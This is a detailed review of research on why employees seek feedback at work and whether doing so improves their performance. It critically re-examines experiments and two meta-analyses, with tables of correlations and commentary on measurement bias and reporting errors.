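Frequency did matter to some managers. Participants had said whether they thought people's abilities and character can change or are mostly fixed, a belief psychologists call an implicit person theory. Those who thought these traits are mostly fixed tended to see frequent requests as attempts to make a good impression. This makes sense, because someone who thinks Robert can't improve will look for another reason he keeps asking.

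Managers rated how much Robert was trying to manage his image on a five-point scale. Those who strongly believed that character is fixed had a predicted rating of 3.60 when he asked often and 3.09 when he asked rarely. For those who believed equally strongly that it can change, the figures were 3.16 and 2.97. These predictions are for managers two standard deviations from the average, and only about one in 40 is that extreme in each direction, so the typical effect would be smaller.

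The content of the request mattered too. Participants were least suspicious of Robert's motives when he asked about weaknesses, only occasionally if his record was average and often if it was superior. In a 1991 field study that De Stobbeleir and colleagues describe, subordinates also thought more highly of managers who sought negative feedback than of those who sought praise. But those managers may have earned their ratings by fixing the faults people pointed out, which the fictional Robert had no time to do.

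The 2008 paper concludes that nearly every way of asking for feedback does an average performer some harm. The experiment can't establish this, because Robert asks for feedback in all eight versions of the story. It can rank the ways of asking, but it can't show whether any of them is better or worse than not asking.

*Proactivity with image in mind* (De Stobbeleir, Ashford and Sully de Luque, 2010) is a later version of the work. According to IEDP's *The Feedback Gamble*, a summary for managers, the employee's record did not strongly affect how people judged frequent requests. The role of the manager's beliefs about change held up, so that finding is safer to rely on.

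Schneider tested it again with 275 supervisors in the United States, recruited online. They read about an employee named Robert, who performed satisfactorily and asked questions either rarely or frequently. The supervisors rated the frequent asker as less confident than the rare asker (4.68 compared with 5.07). But they considered him just as promotable, expected the same future performance, and were just as willing to mentor him or recommend him for career development.

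One significant difference among five outcomes could be luck, but the drop in rated confidence appeared mainly among supervisors who believed that people don't change much, as we would expect from the earlier study. Among supervisors one standard deviation above the mean on that belief, the gap was 0.73 points, and among those one standard deviation below it, the gap was not significant. The story also described Robert's habit as asking questions, which could include requests for information or advice. Some supervisors may have pictured an employee who keeps asking how to do the job, who would look less confident than one who asks for a judgement on finished work.

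The image cost of asking therefore often seems real but narrow. Some managers see frequent askers as unsure of themselves, but there is little evidence that managers also think they are worse at the job. An analyst with a sceptical manager could reduce this cost by asking questions about a draft all at once, or by taking some to a different colleague.

### Expecting bad news

An experiment that tests ego cost separately from image cost has to keep both the request and the answer private. The researcher would then vary how bad the answer is likely to be while keeping it equally useful. If people asked less when they expected worse news, ego cost would be the likely explanation.

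In their 1990 stock experiment, Northcraft and Ashford manipulated how well participants expected to perform and whether they had to ask for feedback in public. According to Schneider, people who expected negative feedback about poor performance sought less feedback than people with positive expectations. Image cost may explain some of this difference, because a person who expects to fail has more reason to hide from the other participants. It probably can't explain all of it, since having an audience made only a marginal difference in the experiment.

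Expectations may also have changed the value of the feedback. Participants who thought they were hopeless at picking stocks might have stopped trying, which would have left them with no use for corrections. They would then have asked for feedback less often even if bad news did not hurt them.

In 1986, Ashford found the opposite among employees, with those who believed they were performing badly seeking more feedback. The stakes could explain the difference. A correction has little value in a stock-picking exercise that ends with the session, so even mild discomfort can outweigh it. It is much more valuable to an employee who is doing badly and may miss a promotion or lose the job.

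### Wanting to learn and wanting to prove oneself

Researchers have also looked for ego cost by comparing people who differ in how much negative feedback threatens them. They usually measure goal orientation, which *A goal orientation model of feedback-seeking behavior* (VandeWalle, 2003) describes as an orientation towards developing or demonstrating one's ability. The idea grew out of psychologist Carol Dweck's research on children in the 1980s.

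A person with a learning goal orientation wants to master new skills. A person with a performance goal orientation wants favourable judgements of the ability they already have and to avoid unfavourable ones. Some researchers measure the wish to avoid unfavourable judgements separately and call it a performance-avoid orientation. Learning and performance orientations are measured on separate scales, so a person may score high on both.

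Suppose a manager writes "the argument in section two doesn't work" on a draft. An analyst who mainly wants to learn sees a problem with section two and a clue about how to write the next report. An analyst who mainly wants to prove their ability may read the same comment as a verdict on whether they are any good. The second analyst then learns less from an equally accurate comment and is hurt more by it.

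Don VandeWalle and Larry Cummings tested this reasoning in 1997. As Schneider reports, people with a stronger learning orientation saw more value and less cost in seeking feedback, and sought more of it. Those with a stronger performance orientation saw more cost and less value, and people with a performance-avoid orientation sought less. *An integrated model of feedback-seeking behavior*, the 2000 survey of 310 salespeople by VandeWalle, Ganesan and colleagues, found a similar pattern for learning orientation.

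These findings support the idea that perceived cost and value matter, but they don't separate ego cost from image cost. A person who wants to demonstrate ability may want to convince the boss, themselves, or both. If they don't ask for feedback, either cost could be the reason, and a single score for perceived cost combines the two.

A carefully worded questionnaire can separate image cost from ego cost. The *Feedback Motives Scale* (2015) measures the wish to defend one's image with statements about what other people will think, such as avoiding requests for fear that others will think poorly of the person asking. It treats ego defence as a separate motive. *A process model of goal orientation and feedback seeking* (Park, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) similarly treats ego cost and self-presentation cost, another name for image cost, as distinct perceptions.

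Park and colleagues also looked at which kind of feedback people chose. According to Schneider, people with a learning orientation preferred feedback that diagnosed their mistakes or showed how they compared with others. Those with a performance-avoid orientation preferred reassuring feedback or none at all. Perceived cost and value accounted for these preferences. The preference for reassurance suggests that people care about the content of the answer as well as the embarrassment of asking, since the embarrassment would be much the same whatever kind of feedback they requested.

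Monitoring can also help distinguish the two costs, because ego cost should discourage monitoring as well as asking, unlike image cost. Schneider cites a 2009 study by Pim Teunissen and colleagues in which people with a stronger performance orientation monitored more because they perceived higher costs. This suggests that they were mainly concerned about their image.

### Meaning to ask and then not asking

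Counting requests for feedback does not distinguish people who never wanted it from people who wanted it but became too nervous to ask. Levy and colleagues (1995) tried to separate the two groups in *Situational and Individual Determinants of Feedback Seeking*. They gave participants a computerised scheduling task and recorded whether they intended to seek feedback, how often they sought it, and whether they reconsidered their intentions. They also measured participants' self-esteem and public self-consciousness.

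According to Schneider's summary, people sought less feedback in more public settings. The design can also show whether an audience stops people from wanting to ask or makes them back out of a request they had already planned. The difference matters to a manager who wants more questions, because employees who see no point in asking need to hear why feedback is useful, while those who keep backing out may only need a private place to ask.

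Changes of mind can also help separate image cost from ego cost. If a participant plans to ask but drops the plan after learning that others will see the request, image cost is the likely reason, because the usefulness of the answer and the pain of hearing it haven't changed. A participant who drops the plan in private may be protecting their ego, but may also have decided that the answer isn't worth the effort. Public settings therefore provide better evidence about image cost than private ones do about ego cost.

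### How the costs combine

Most of these experiments changed one cost at a time. In *Testing Multiple Motives in Feedback Seeking*, Hays and Williams (2011) studied the usefulness of feedback and the desire to protect one's ego and image together. They found that the effect of one motive depends on the strength of the others.

This is consistent with the cost-value model. Although the model simply adds up the costs, it predicts interactions because it ends in a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier invented example, asking the manager for feedback had a total cost of 6 points in private and 11 in a full meeting, and the whole difference was image cost. The audience changes the analyst's decision only when the feedback is worth between 6 and 11 points. If it is worth 4, the analyst won't ask in either place, and if it is worth 15, the analyst will ask in both.

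An experiment could therefore find no effect of an audience, even if every participant felt embarrassed to ask, if the task mattered very little to them or a great deal. This may explain the weak result of 1990, since a stock-picking exercise gave participants little reason to want feedback. Ashford and Northcraft raised the opposite possibility for workplaces, where rewards that depend strongly on performance might make feedback so valuable that most people would ask for it despite their fears.

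## What predicts feedback seeking across studies

Laboratory experiments show how people ask for feedback, but employees decide whether to ask a manager they will keep working with. The broadest evidence on how employees behave is the meta-analysis by Anseel and colleagues, which covers research from 1983, when the original model was published, to 2011. The researchers searched four databases, dissertations and conference programmes, and asked prominent people in the field for papers their search had missed. Including unpublished work matters because journals prefer studies that find an effect, so averaging only published results tends to overstate it.

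### Which studies counted

To be included, a study had to measure how often people actually sought feedback, in a workplace or a close simulation of one. This ruled out studies of intentions, of responses to a story, and of students in class. A student who asks a teacher for feedback may have less to fear than an employee who asks a boss, since giving feedback is part of a teacher's job.

These rules excluded some well-known evidence for the model. For example, Don VandeWalle and Larry Cummings's 1997 research on goal orientation consisted of a classroom study and a scenario study, so neither was eligible. The meta-analysis is therefore a fairly independent check on whether such findings hold at work.

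Of the 69 articles that met the criteria, 36 reported only an overall score for feedback seeking. The other 33 reported inquiry separately, and some also reported monitoring. Two of the researchers extracted the numbers, and they agreed more than 90% of the time on 15 articles that both coded.

The table gives the main results for overall feedback seeking. Where ρ and the credibility value have opposite signs, the relationship may not hold everywhere.

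| Predictor | Studies (k) | People (N) | ρ | Credibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived value of feedback | 8 | 1,517 | .44 | .31 |
| Perceived cost of feedback | 10 | 1,512 | −.17 | .09 |
| Time in the organisation | 11 | 2,722 | −.19 | −.06 |
| Time in the job | 13 | 3,089 | −.15 | −.01 |
| Age | 13 | 2,292 | −.13 | −.05 |
| Desire for feedback from others | 4 | 770 | .35 | .27 |
| Learning goal orientation | 10 | 4,462 | .14 | −.05 |
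| Performance goal orientation | 7 | 1,577 | .20 | −.02 |
| Self-esteem | 4 | 826 | .04 | −.15 |
| Self-efficacy | 5 | 1,055 | .21 | .06 |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | 6 | 2,912 | −.07 | .13 |
| Uncertainty about rewards | 3 | 651 | −.12 | .15 |
| Role ambiguity | 9 | 1,546 | .00 | −.29 |
| Positive feedback received | 4 | 695 | .23 | .18 |
| Negative feedback received | 3 | 556 | .26 | .17 |
| Credibility of the source | 5 | 613 | .12 | −.03 |
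| Transformational leadership | 3 | 2,385 | .33 | .33 |
| Quality of the relationship | 5 | 839 | .17 | .17 |

### Value and cost

The cost-value model's two central predictions are that employees seek feedback more when they value it more, and less when they see a higher cost in seeking it. Both correlations have the predicted sign (.44 for value and −.17 for cost), and on these figures value seems to matter much more than cost.

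Part of that gap may come from the questionnaires. A habit of agreeing with any statement raises the correlation between value and seeking, but it moves the negative correlation between cost and seeking towards zero. If the same employees rated value, cost and seeking, the real gap is smaller than the measured one.

A bigger problem is that the overall figures combine asking for feedback with watching for it. Perceived cost correlates −.25 with asking, across eight studies, and −.01 with watching, across seven. Perceived value correlates .29 with asking and .37 with watching, across four studies each. An employee's decision to ask therefore seems to depend about equally on value and cost. Cost looks weak overall because it is almost uncorrelated with watching.

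Separating the two also makes the effect of cost more consistent. For overall feedback seeking, the average correlation is −.17, with an estimated standard deviation of .20 between settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the correlation is positive in about one workplace in five, so employees there who see a higher cost seek more feedback. For asking alone, the standard deviation is only .08 and the credibility value is −.15, so employees who see a higher cost should ask less almost everywhere.

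The result for watching is harder to interpret. A high image cost should lead some people to watch instead of asking, which would produce a positive correlation. The average correlation is nearly zero, but the credibility value of .16 implies that about one workplace in ten has a correlation higher than that, so some employees may be making this switch. If the questionnaires asked only about the embarrassment of asking, they also did not measure inference cost, the main cost of watching.

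Anseel and colleagues nevertheless mark the prediction about cost as unsupported because the credibility value was positive. Under their stated rule, a prediction is supported if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the predicted side of zero, and the interval for cost runs from −.23 to −.11. In the results table, they also mark the predictions about learning goal orientation, tolerance for ambiguity, source credibility and the link with job performance as unsupported, although all four pass the same rule.

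That is a stricter test than the prediction called for, because a relationship can be negative on average without being negative in every office. (The same table lists the predicted direction for cost and tolerance for ambiguity as positive, although the text predicts negative relationships for both.)

These confidence intervals, like the one for perceived value, are probably too narrow. Intervals based on how much the studies differ would run from about −.31 to −.03 for cost and from .05 to .24 for learning goal orientation, so both would still exclude zero. The intervals would be −.20 to .07 for tolerance for ambiguity and −.03 to .26 for source credibility, so those two averages could be due to chance.

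### Asking depends on the other person

Cost is one of several predictors that seem to affect asking and watching differently. The next table compares the corrected correlations, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Predictor | Asking | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | .29 (4) | .37 (4) |
| Perceived cost | −.25 (8) | −.01 (7) |
| Quality of the relationship | .43 (3) | −.02 (1) |
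| Credibility of the source | .22 (4) | .02 (3) |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | −.07 (2) | −.30 (3) |
| Time in the organisation | −.19 (6) | −.21 (4) |
| Time in the job | −.22 (4) | −.20 (4) |
| Age | −.12 (6) | −.23 (4) |

Employees ask for feedback more when they have a good relationship with the other person and believe that person knows the work. Neither factor has much connection with how much they watch for feedback. This fits the cost-value model, because asking a friendly manager is less embarrassing and an expert one gives a more useful answer. Watching may depend more on the employee. People who are uncomfortable with ambiguity watch more, and the three studies behind that result agree closely.

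Some of these comparisons rest on little data. The corrected correlation of −.02 between relationship quality and watching comes from one study of 134 people. The paper gives the uncorrected correlation as −.20, but correcting for unreliable questionnaires moves a correlation away from zero, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The −.20 is probably a misprint, because the confidence interval is centred near −.02.

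The differences bear on whether asking and watching reflect the same underlying tendency. If they did, researchers could measure either one and reach the same conclusions. Ashford found a correlation of .54 between them in 1986, and the pooled correlation is no higher. Both correlations are well below the reliability of the questionnaires, which averages just over .8 for each behaviour.

Anseel and colleagues conclude that overall feedback seeking combines two different behaviours, asking for feedback and watching for it. They recommend that researchers measure both or limit their conclusions to the one they measured. The same caution applies to their own overall averages, because more than half of the articles did not report the two behaviours separately.

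Leaders also seem to make a difference. Transformational leaders attend to each person's needs and encourage people to question assumptions and look for better ways to work. Their employees seek more feedback, with a correlation of .33 that hardly varies across three studies. In three other studies, feedback seeking correlates .40 with the feedback environment, which is how supportive of feedback employees find their everyday dealings at work.

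Whitaker, Dahling and Levy (2007) studied the feedback environment in 170 pairs of supervisors and subordinates. Subordinates who saw the environment as supportive sought more feedback. Among co-workers, the strength of this link depended on how much effort it took to get feedback. This evidence is useful because most research on the costs of asking concerns embarrassment, and much less concerns effort.

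A supportive environment and a good relationship with the manager may be almost the same thing in practice. *Feedback environment* (Katz, Rauvola and Rudolph, 2021) reports a corrected correlation of .81 between the two, across 112 samples and 31,089 workers. Their correlations with feedback seeking, .43 and .40, therefore probably reflect the same effect. An employee who gets on well with a manager is likely to give high ratings on both questionnaires.

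Employees' attitudes toward feedback also predict how much they ask for it. Dahling, Chau and O'Malley (2012), in *Correlates and Consequences of Feedback Orientation in Organizations*, describe feedback orientation as seeing feedback as useful, feeling accountable for acting on it, being aware of social information and feeling self-assured when dealing with feedback. In the 2015 meta-analysis, feedback orientation correlates .41 with asking for feedback, across four studies. Some of this correlation follows from the definition, because a person who scores high already believes that feedback is useful.

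Katz and colleagues found a correlation of .42 between feedback orientation and the feedback environment, perhaps because people come to like feedback in places where others give it well. Squaring each predictor's correlation with asking gives the share of variation in asking that it accounts for, which is about 17% for feedback orientation and 16% for the feedback environment. Combining figures from the two meta-analyses suggests that together they account for about 23%, compared with 33% if they were unrelated. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies, but it leaves most of the variation in asking unexplained.

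### Experience and age

Older employees and those with longer tenure seek less feedback. The correlations are small, from −.13 to −.19, but they are among the best supported in the meta-analysis, with 11 to 13 studies each and credibility values that stay below zero.

As in Ashford's 1986 study, more experienced employees watch for feedback less and ask for it less. Here the two correlations are about the same size, which embarrassment alone would not explain. Age correlates more strongly with watching (−.23) than with asking (−.12), but that difference could be chance.

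The pattern favours Herd's suggestion that people learn to judge their own work, but embarrassment may still contribute. An employee may avoid asking both because they need less feedback and because they find asking awkward, and a correlation can't show how much each reason matters.

Most of these studies compare newcomers with veterans at one point in time. Such comparisons can mislead because the people who stay may differ from those who leave. If employees who badly want feedback get frustrated and quit, veterans will seek less of it on average than newcomers, even if no individual starts seeking less over time.

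*Beyond the strategies of feedback seeking*, a review chapter, reports that some researchers who followed people over time found direct inquiry fairly stable, while others found that it declines as employees stay longer. The transferred employees studied by Callister and Kramer showed both patterns, depending on whether they asked supervisors or peers.

### Confidence and goals

Studies don't show that people with low self-esteem seek less feedback, although ego cost should make them avoid it because they should find criticism more painful. The correlation between self-esteem and feedback seeking is .04, with a confidence interval from −.04 to .12.

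Anseel and colleagues nevertheless list high self-esteem in their abstract among the traits that go with more feedback seeking. They report in their results that their prediction about self-esteem failed, and in their discussion they list high self-efficacy instead, so the abstract probably names the wrong trait.

Self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to do a particular task or kind of task, has a correlation of .21 with feedback seeking across five studies. A salesperson may have a low opinion of themselves in general but be sure they can sell. This confidence could make criticism less threatening, as the model suggests. It could also result from feedback, since people who learn how to improve have good reason to feel more capable.

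The results for goal orientation are more surprising. People who want to learn seek more feedback, as researchers expected, but the correlation is only .14. People who want to demonstrate their ability also seek more feedback, with a correlation of .20, although earlier research had suggested that they see more cost and less value in asking.

Anseel and colleagues had treated the link between performance goal orientation and feedback seeking as an open question, because feedback can help a person outperform colleagues and asking for it can impress a boss, but asking can also reveal a weakness. They suggest that the positive result may come mainly from people who want to prove themselves, and that people who mostly want to avoid looking incompetent might behave differently. Many older questionnaires combined these two motives, and too few studies had measured them separately to allow a meta-analysis.

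The figures don't show that wanting to prove oneself (performance goal orientation) predicts feedback seeking more strongly than wanting to learn (learning goal orientation). If the interval for performance goal orientation reflected the differences between studies, it would run from about .06 to .33, which covers most of the range for learning goal orientation. Both relationships also vary a good deal, and the estimated spread implies that the correlation between learning goal orientation and feedback seeking would be negative in about one workplace in six.

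### Praise and criticism

Employees who receive a lot of positive feedback seek more feedback (.23). The meta-analysis also found a positive relationship between receiving negative feedback and seeking feedback. The cost-value model made no clear prediction about this relationship, because criticism makes further feedback both more useful and more painful.

The paper gives two figures for its size, .26 in the results table and .46 in the text, and attributes both to three studies. The table is right, since the standard correction turns the uncorrected correlation of .21 into .26. The .46 figure appears elsewhere in the paper as the result of a single study of 387 people, which measured only asking for feedback.

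At .26, negative feedback is only about as strong a predictor of feedback seeking as praise. The mistake therefore affects the conclusion of Anseel and colleagues, who call negative feedback a strong predictor and infer that, after poor performance, the usefulness of a correction may outweigh the hurt.

The order of events is also unclear. Someone who often asks for feedback will hear more praise and more criticism than someone who never asks, so seeking feedback could produce both correlations. To show that criticism makes people seek more feedback, researchers would have to measure how often people sought it before and after being criticized.

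In the study of 387 people, criticism and praise seemed to have different effects. Negative feedback had a correlation of .46 with asking and .11 with watching, while positive feedback had a correlation of .09 with asking and .16 with watching. An employee who has just heard that a report is weak may need to ask what is wrong with it, because a colleague's facial expression won't explain that. But this is one study, and frequent questions might have drawn out more criticism than praise.

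### The puzzle of uncertainty

The results for uncertainty fit the theory least well. The theory predicts that uncertain employees will seek more feedback, but Anseel and colleagues did not find this relationship for either of the two kinds of uncertainty they examined.

Role ambiguity means being unclear about what a job involves and what other people expect. Its average correlation with feedback seeking is .00 across nine studies. The correlations vary too much between studies to support Anseel and colleagues' description of the relationship as virtually nonexistent. With about 170 people per study, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about .08, but the actual figure was .21. After correction, the estimated spread implies a correlation above .29 in one workplace in ten and below −.29 in another one in ten. Unclear roles seem to go with more feedback seeking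 in some workplaces and less in others.

The other kind, contingency uncertainty, is doubt about whether good performance will lead to rewards such as promotion. Its correlation with feedback seeking is −.12, so more uncertain employees seek slightly less feedback. This figure comes from only three studies with 651 people. The published confidence interval, −.22 to −.02, just excludes zero, but an interval based on the differences between the studies would run from about −.38 to .15. The evidence therefore doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't establish that the true relationship is negative either.

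A negative relationship would be plausible for this kind of uncertainty, because doubt about rewards can lower the value of feedback, even though doubt about one's own performance should raise it. An analyst who suspects that promotions go to the manager's friends has less use for advice on writing good reports than one who is sure that good reports lead to promotion.

Anseel and colleagues suggest that both results may reflect a loop in which uncertainty leads people to seek feedback and the feedback then reduces their uncertainty. If the first effect is stronger in some workplaces and the second in others, the results will look inconsistent, as they do for role ambiguity.

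The meta-analysis could not test this idea because it included too few studies that followed people over time. To test it well, researchers could ask the same employees every week how uncertain they were and how often they sought feedback. If the idea is right, employees will seek more feedback after a week in which they were more uncertain than usual, and they will be less uncertain after a week in which they sought more feedback than usual. Comparing each employee with their own average removes the effect of lasting differences between employees, such as shyness.

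To test the first half of the explanation more directly, a firm could give a random half of its new employees a detailed account of what their jobs require, then count how often each group asks for feedback. If uncertainty makes employees ask for feedback, the better-informed group should ask less often.

Callister and Kramer found that transferred employees who were clearer about their roles later asked their peers for less feedback. This supports the idea that uncertainty leads people to seek feedback, at least from peers.

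In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of newcomers, defined as people who had been in an organisation for no more than a year when the research began. Newcomers who sought more feedback tended to be clearer about their roles. The correlation was .21 across 15 samples and 5,328 people, with an average of six weeks between the two measurements.

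Role clarity is the opposite of role ambiguity, so this result amounts to a correlation of −.21 between ambiguity and feedback seeking, compared with .00 in the 2015 meta-analysis. We would expect this difference if feedback reduces uncertainty and newcomers have the most to learn, but the two meta-analyses also used different methods and studies.

The newcomers' result has another possible explanation. A helpful manager may explain the job well and also be easy to ask, so their employees would have clear roles and seek a lot of feedback even if the feedback taught them nothing. In the 2007 study by Whitaker and colleagues, subordinates in a supportive feedback environment reported both more feedback seeking and clearer roles. Among the newcomers, mentoring and support from colleagues had a correlation of .32 with role clarity, higher than the correlation between feedback seeking and role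 clarity.

Bauer and colleagues also found that newcomers who sought more feedback were better able to do their tasks (correlation .25, eight samples) and felt more accepted by their coworkers (.32, seven samples). Feedback seeking had a correlation of .15 with newcomers' sense that they fitted the job or organisation, but this came from only three samples and was not statistically significant.

The result for acceptance is unexpected because feedback is supposed to be about people's work. In *The effects of newcomer proactive behaviours on socialization outcomes*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) pooled 45 samples with 11,508 people and treated feedback seeking and information seeking as a single behaviour called sensemaking. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary, sensemaking was more closely related to clear roles and mastery of tasks, while building relationships was more closely related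 to fitting in socially.

In the 2015 meta-analysis, employees who sought more feedback also put more effort into building relationships, with a correlation of .53 across four studies. A newcomer who asks a colleague to look over a draft may get to know the colleague while learning what is wrong with the draft. Asking for that kind of help is easier, too, once colleagues have been inviting the newcomer to lunch for a few weeks.

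## Does seeking feedback improve performance?

Ashford and Cummings expected feedback seeking to help employees reach their goals, which at work usually include performing well. By 2011 researchers described the benefits of feedback seeking as well established. But Anseel and colleagues pooled the evidence and found a correlation of only .07 between feedback seeking and job performance. Zhang, Qin and Liu (2020), in *Does seek feedback improve performance?*, pooled a larger set of studies and found a correlation of .329.

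### Two very different averages

The 2015 figure comes from 11 studies with 1,910 people, and the 2020 figure from 62 studies with 15,141. Zhang and colleagues also separated task performance (doing the core duties of a job) from innovative performance (coming up with new ideas and putting them to use).

Each squared correlation in the table is the share of the variation in performance that feedback seeking accounts for. An employee who seeks feedback one standard deviation more than average seeks it more than about 84% of colleagues do. The correlation is the best guess of how many standard deviations above average that employee's performance will be. The last column converts this into the number of colleagues, out of 100, whom the employee would be expected to outperform.

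| Result | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Colleagues outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: job performance | .07 | 0.5% | 53 |
| 2020: all performance | .329 | 11% | 63 |
| 2020: task performance | .258 | 7% | 60 |
| 2020: innovative performance | .409 | 17% | 66 |

Suppose a firm scores its analysts' reports out of 100, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. For an analyst who seeks a lot of feedback, the 2015 result predicts a score of 70.7, and the overall 2020 result predicts 73.3. Nobody would notice a 0.7-point difference in a single report, but a manager might notice the modest 3.3-point difference over a year.

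The correlation between feedback seeking and performance varies a lot around both averages. In the 2015 data, the credibility value is −.12, and the estimated spread implies that the correlation is negative in about one workplace in three, meaning that employees there who seek more feedback tend to perform worse. The spread in the 2020 data implies a negative correlation with task performance in about one workplace in eight.

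The 2015 confidence interval, .02 to .12, is too narrow because, like the others in that paper, it doesn't allow for the differences between studies. An interval that did would run from about −.03 to .17, so the true average could be zero.

Corrections for unreliable questionnaires don't explain the gap. Anseel and colleagues' correction raised their figure from .06 to .07. Zhang and colleagues list one correlation for each relationship, without reliabilities or corrected values, so their averages appear to be uncorrected. Correcting .329 with the average reliabilities from the 2015 paper would raise it to about .39, widening the gap.

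The two meta-analyses differ mainly in the studies they include. The literature search for the 2015 meta-analysis ended in 2011, and 45 of the 62 studies in the 2020 meta-analysis date from 2012 or later. Many of the newer studies come from China, and many measured performance in a way that tends to raise the correlation.

### Who reports the performance

In same-source data, one person reports both their feedback seeking and their performance. For example, an employee might answer both "How often do you ask your supervisor for feedback?" and "How well do you meet the requirements of your job?" Other studies use separate raters, usually the employee for feedback seeking and the supervisor for performance. Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs, and also separated studies that collected all their data at one time from those that collected it over a period.

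| How researchers collected the data | Samples (k) | People (N) | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time, same source | 29 | 7,761 | .433 | .357 to .502 |
| One time, separate raters | 22 | 5,325 | .258 | .185 to .328 |
| Over time, same source | 2 | 180 | .250 | .106 to .383 |
| Over time, separate raters | 9 | 1,875 | .154 | .069 to .237 |

The correlation between feedback seeking and performance is largest in studies where one person answered every question in one sitting. Feedback seeking accounts for 19% of the variation in performance in those studies, but only about 2% in studies that used separate raters and collected data over time.

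People may tend to agree with any statement on both questionnaires, and they may also want to appear conscientious, which would lead them to claim that they seek feedback and perform well. Suppose these tendencies produce 24% of the variation in each set of answers and are unrelated to how people behave. If the real correlation is .258, the other 76% of the variation contributes .76 × .258 = .20, and the shared tendencies add .24. The total is .44, close to the .433 found in same-source studies. A fairly ordinary amount of bias could therefore account for the whole difference.

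Some of that difference may be real, though. Employees know about work that their supervisors never see, such as calming down a customer. A supervisor's rating would miss any improvement in that work that came from feedback.

Even with separate raters, a supervisor who is impressed by questions may give a higher rating to an employee whose reports are no better than anyone else's. When the fictional Bob had a strong record, managers rated him more highly if he asked for feedback.

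Objective measures, such as sales figures, avoid this problem. In the six samples that had them (1,243 people), feedback seeking had a correlation of .196 with objective performance, compared with .254 for other people's ratings. This suggests that the link isn't only due to feedback seekers making a good impression. But the interval for objective performance runs from .036 to .347, so the link could be tiny or larger than the one for ratings.

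The two meta-analyses are much closer on these comparisons. The 2020 figure for separate raters over time is .154, and the uncorrected 2015 figure is .06. Allowing for differences between studies, the interval for the 2015 figure extends up to about .15, which is well inside the 2020 interval of .069 to .237. A reasonable estimate of the link with performance as other people judge it is between .05 and .20. Employees' ratings of themselves account for a good deal of the headline figure of .329.

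Missing studies are probably a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues included a dozen Chinese theses, which are less likely than journal articles to go unseen when their results are unremarkable. They also estimate that it would take 8,864 unseen studies with no effect to make the overall correlation non-significant. That estimate is reassuring about missing studies, but it doesn't correct for bias in the studies they found.

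### Where the studies come from

The correlation is also higher in East Asian samples (.393) than in Western ones (.181). Most of the East Asian samples (32 of 38) come from mainland China, and the rest come from South Korea, Taiwan and Macau. Of the 20 Western samples, 17 come from the United States.

The East Asian correlation of .393 doesn't match its confidence interval of .346 to .467, because an estimate should lie near the middle of its interval and .393 is much closer to the bottom. The interval and the test statistic both imply a correlation of about .41, which also fits better with the overall average of .329. Correcting this small error would make the regional difference slightly larger.

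It is tempting to look for a cultural explanation, but the East Asian and Western studies also differ in other ways. The study list shows how many samples in each region used same-source data collected at one time, and how many measured innovative performance. Both features go with higher correlations. (Three American samples combined self-ratings with other ratings, and the table counts them as same-source, as the 2020 totals do.)

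| Region | Samples | Same source, one time | Innovative performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 38 | 21 | 20 | .393 |
| West | 20 | 7 | 3 | .181 |

If region made no difference and every sample had the average correlation for its method of data collection, the East Asian average would be about .34 and the Western average about .30, a gap of about .05. The actual gap is .21, so by this rough calculation the mix of methods probably explains only about a quarter of it.

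Regional differences are unlikely to explain the same-source bias. More of the same-source studies are East Asian, so if only region mattered, their average would still be higher than that of the studies with separate raters over time, but only by about .06. The actual difference is .28.

The type of performance measured also differed by method. Twelve of the 29 same-source samples measured innovation, but only one of the nine that used separate raters over time did. Zhang and colleagues tested region, method and type of performance one at a time, so their results can't show how much each matters with the others held constant. Analyzing all three together would better separate their effects, but the estimates might be imprecise because only four East Asian samples used separate raters over time.

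The correlation between feedback seeking and performance was about the same among newcomers (.302) as among established employees (.338), even though newcomers should have the most to gain from feedback. It also made little difference whether employees sought feedback only from leaders (.305) or from colleagues as well (.358).

### Asking compared with watching

Asking usually gives clearer information than watching. If clearer information leads to better work, asking should be more closely related to performance than watching is. Both meta-analyses report that pattern. The number of studies is in brackets.

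| Outcome | Asking | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: job performance | .13 (4) | −.03 (2) |
| 2020: all performance | .350 (55) | .288 (16) |
| 2020: task performance | .276 (26) | .046 (6) |
| 2020: innovative performance | .436 (21) | .412 (10) |

Anseel and colleagues treat the 2015 difference between asking for feedback and watching for it as established. They counted the two as different if their confidence intervals didn't overlap, and they state that these intervals don't. But the printed intervals overlap slightly, running from .05 to .21 for asking and from −.12 to .06 for watching, so the difference fails their test.

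The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether asking and watching differ, because intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is statistically significant. But the intervals are also too narrow. The difference is .16, with a standard error of about .12 once disagreement between studies is included. With only two studies of watching, the difference could easily be chance. Anseel and colleagues suggest that organisations might want to encourage asking in particular if only asking improves performance, but this result doesn't establish that condition.

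The 2020 results for task performance show a bigger gap between asking and watching, but the two averages come from different samples. Five of the six samples for watching are American, while only ten of the 26 for asking are Western. Judging by the sample sizes, three of the six samples for watching are missing from the average for asking. The printed interval for watching, −.005 to .097, doesn't account for differences between studies. An interval that did would be wider, roughly −.06 to .16, but still just below the one for asking, which starts at .182.

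Watching seems to matter a lot for innovation (a correlation of .412) and hardly at all for ordinary tasks (.046). This contrast is even less secure, because nine of the ten samples behind the .412 are Chinese, and in seven of the ten the same person reported both the watching and the innovation. The difference could reflect the kind of work, the country or who filled in the questionnaire.

Asking for feedback may also have an advantage over watching for it because asking makes a good impression on supervisors. Supervisors notice employees who ask them for feedback more easily than those who quietly watch them. If the supervisor also rates performance, employees who ask could get higher ratings even if their work is no better. Researchers could test this by comparing asking and watching in the same employees, using a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinion.

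### Creative work

Feedback from other people may be especially useful for creative work. A salesperson can count sales, but someone who has thought of a new way to run meetings can't learn much about the idea by looking at it again. Asking several people also brings different objections and suggestions. This would explain why the 2020 correlation is higher for innovative performance than for task performance. However, 20 of the 23 innovation samples are East Asian, which alone could produce about half the difference.

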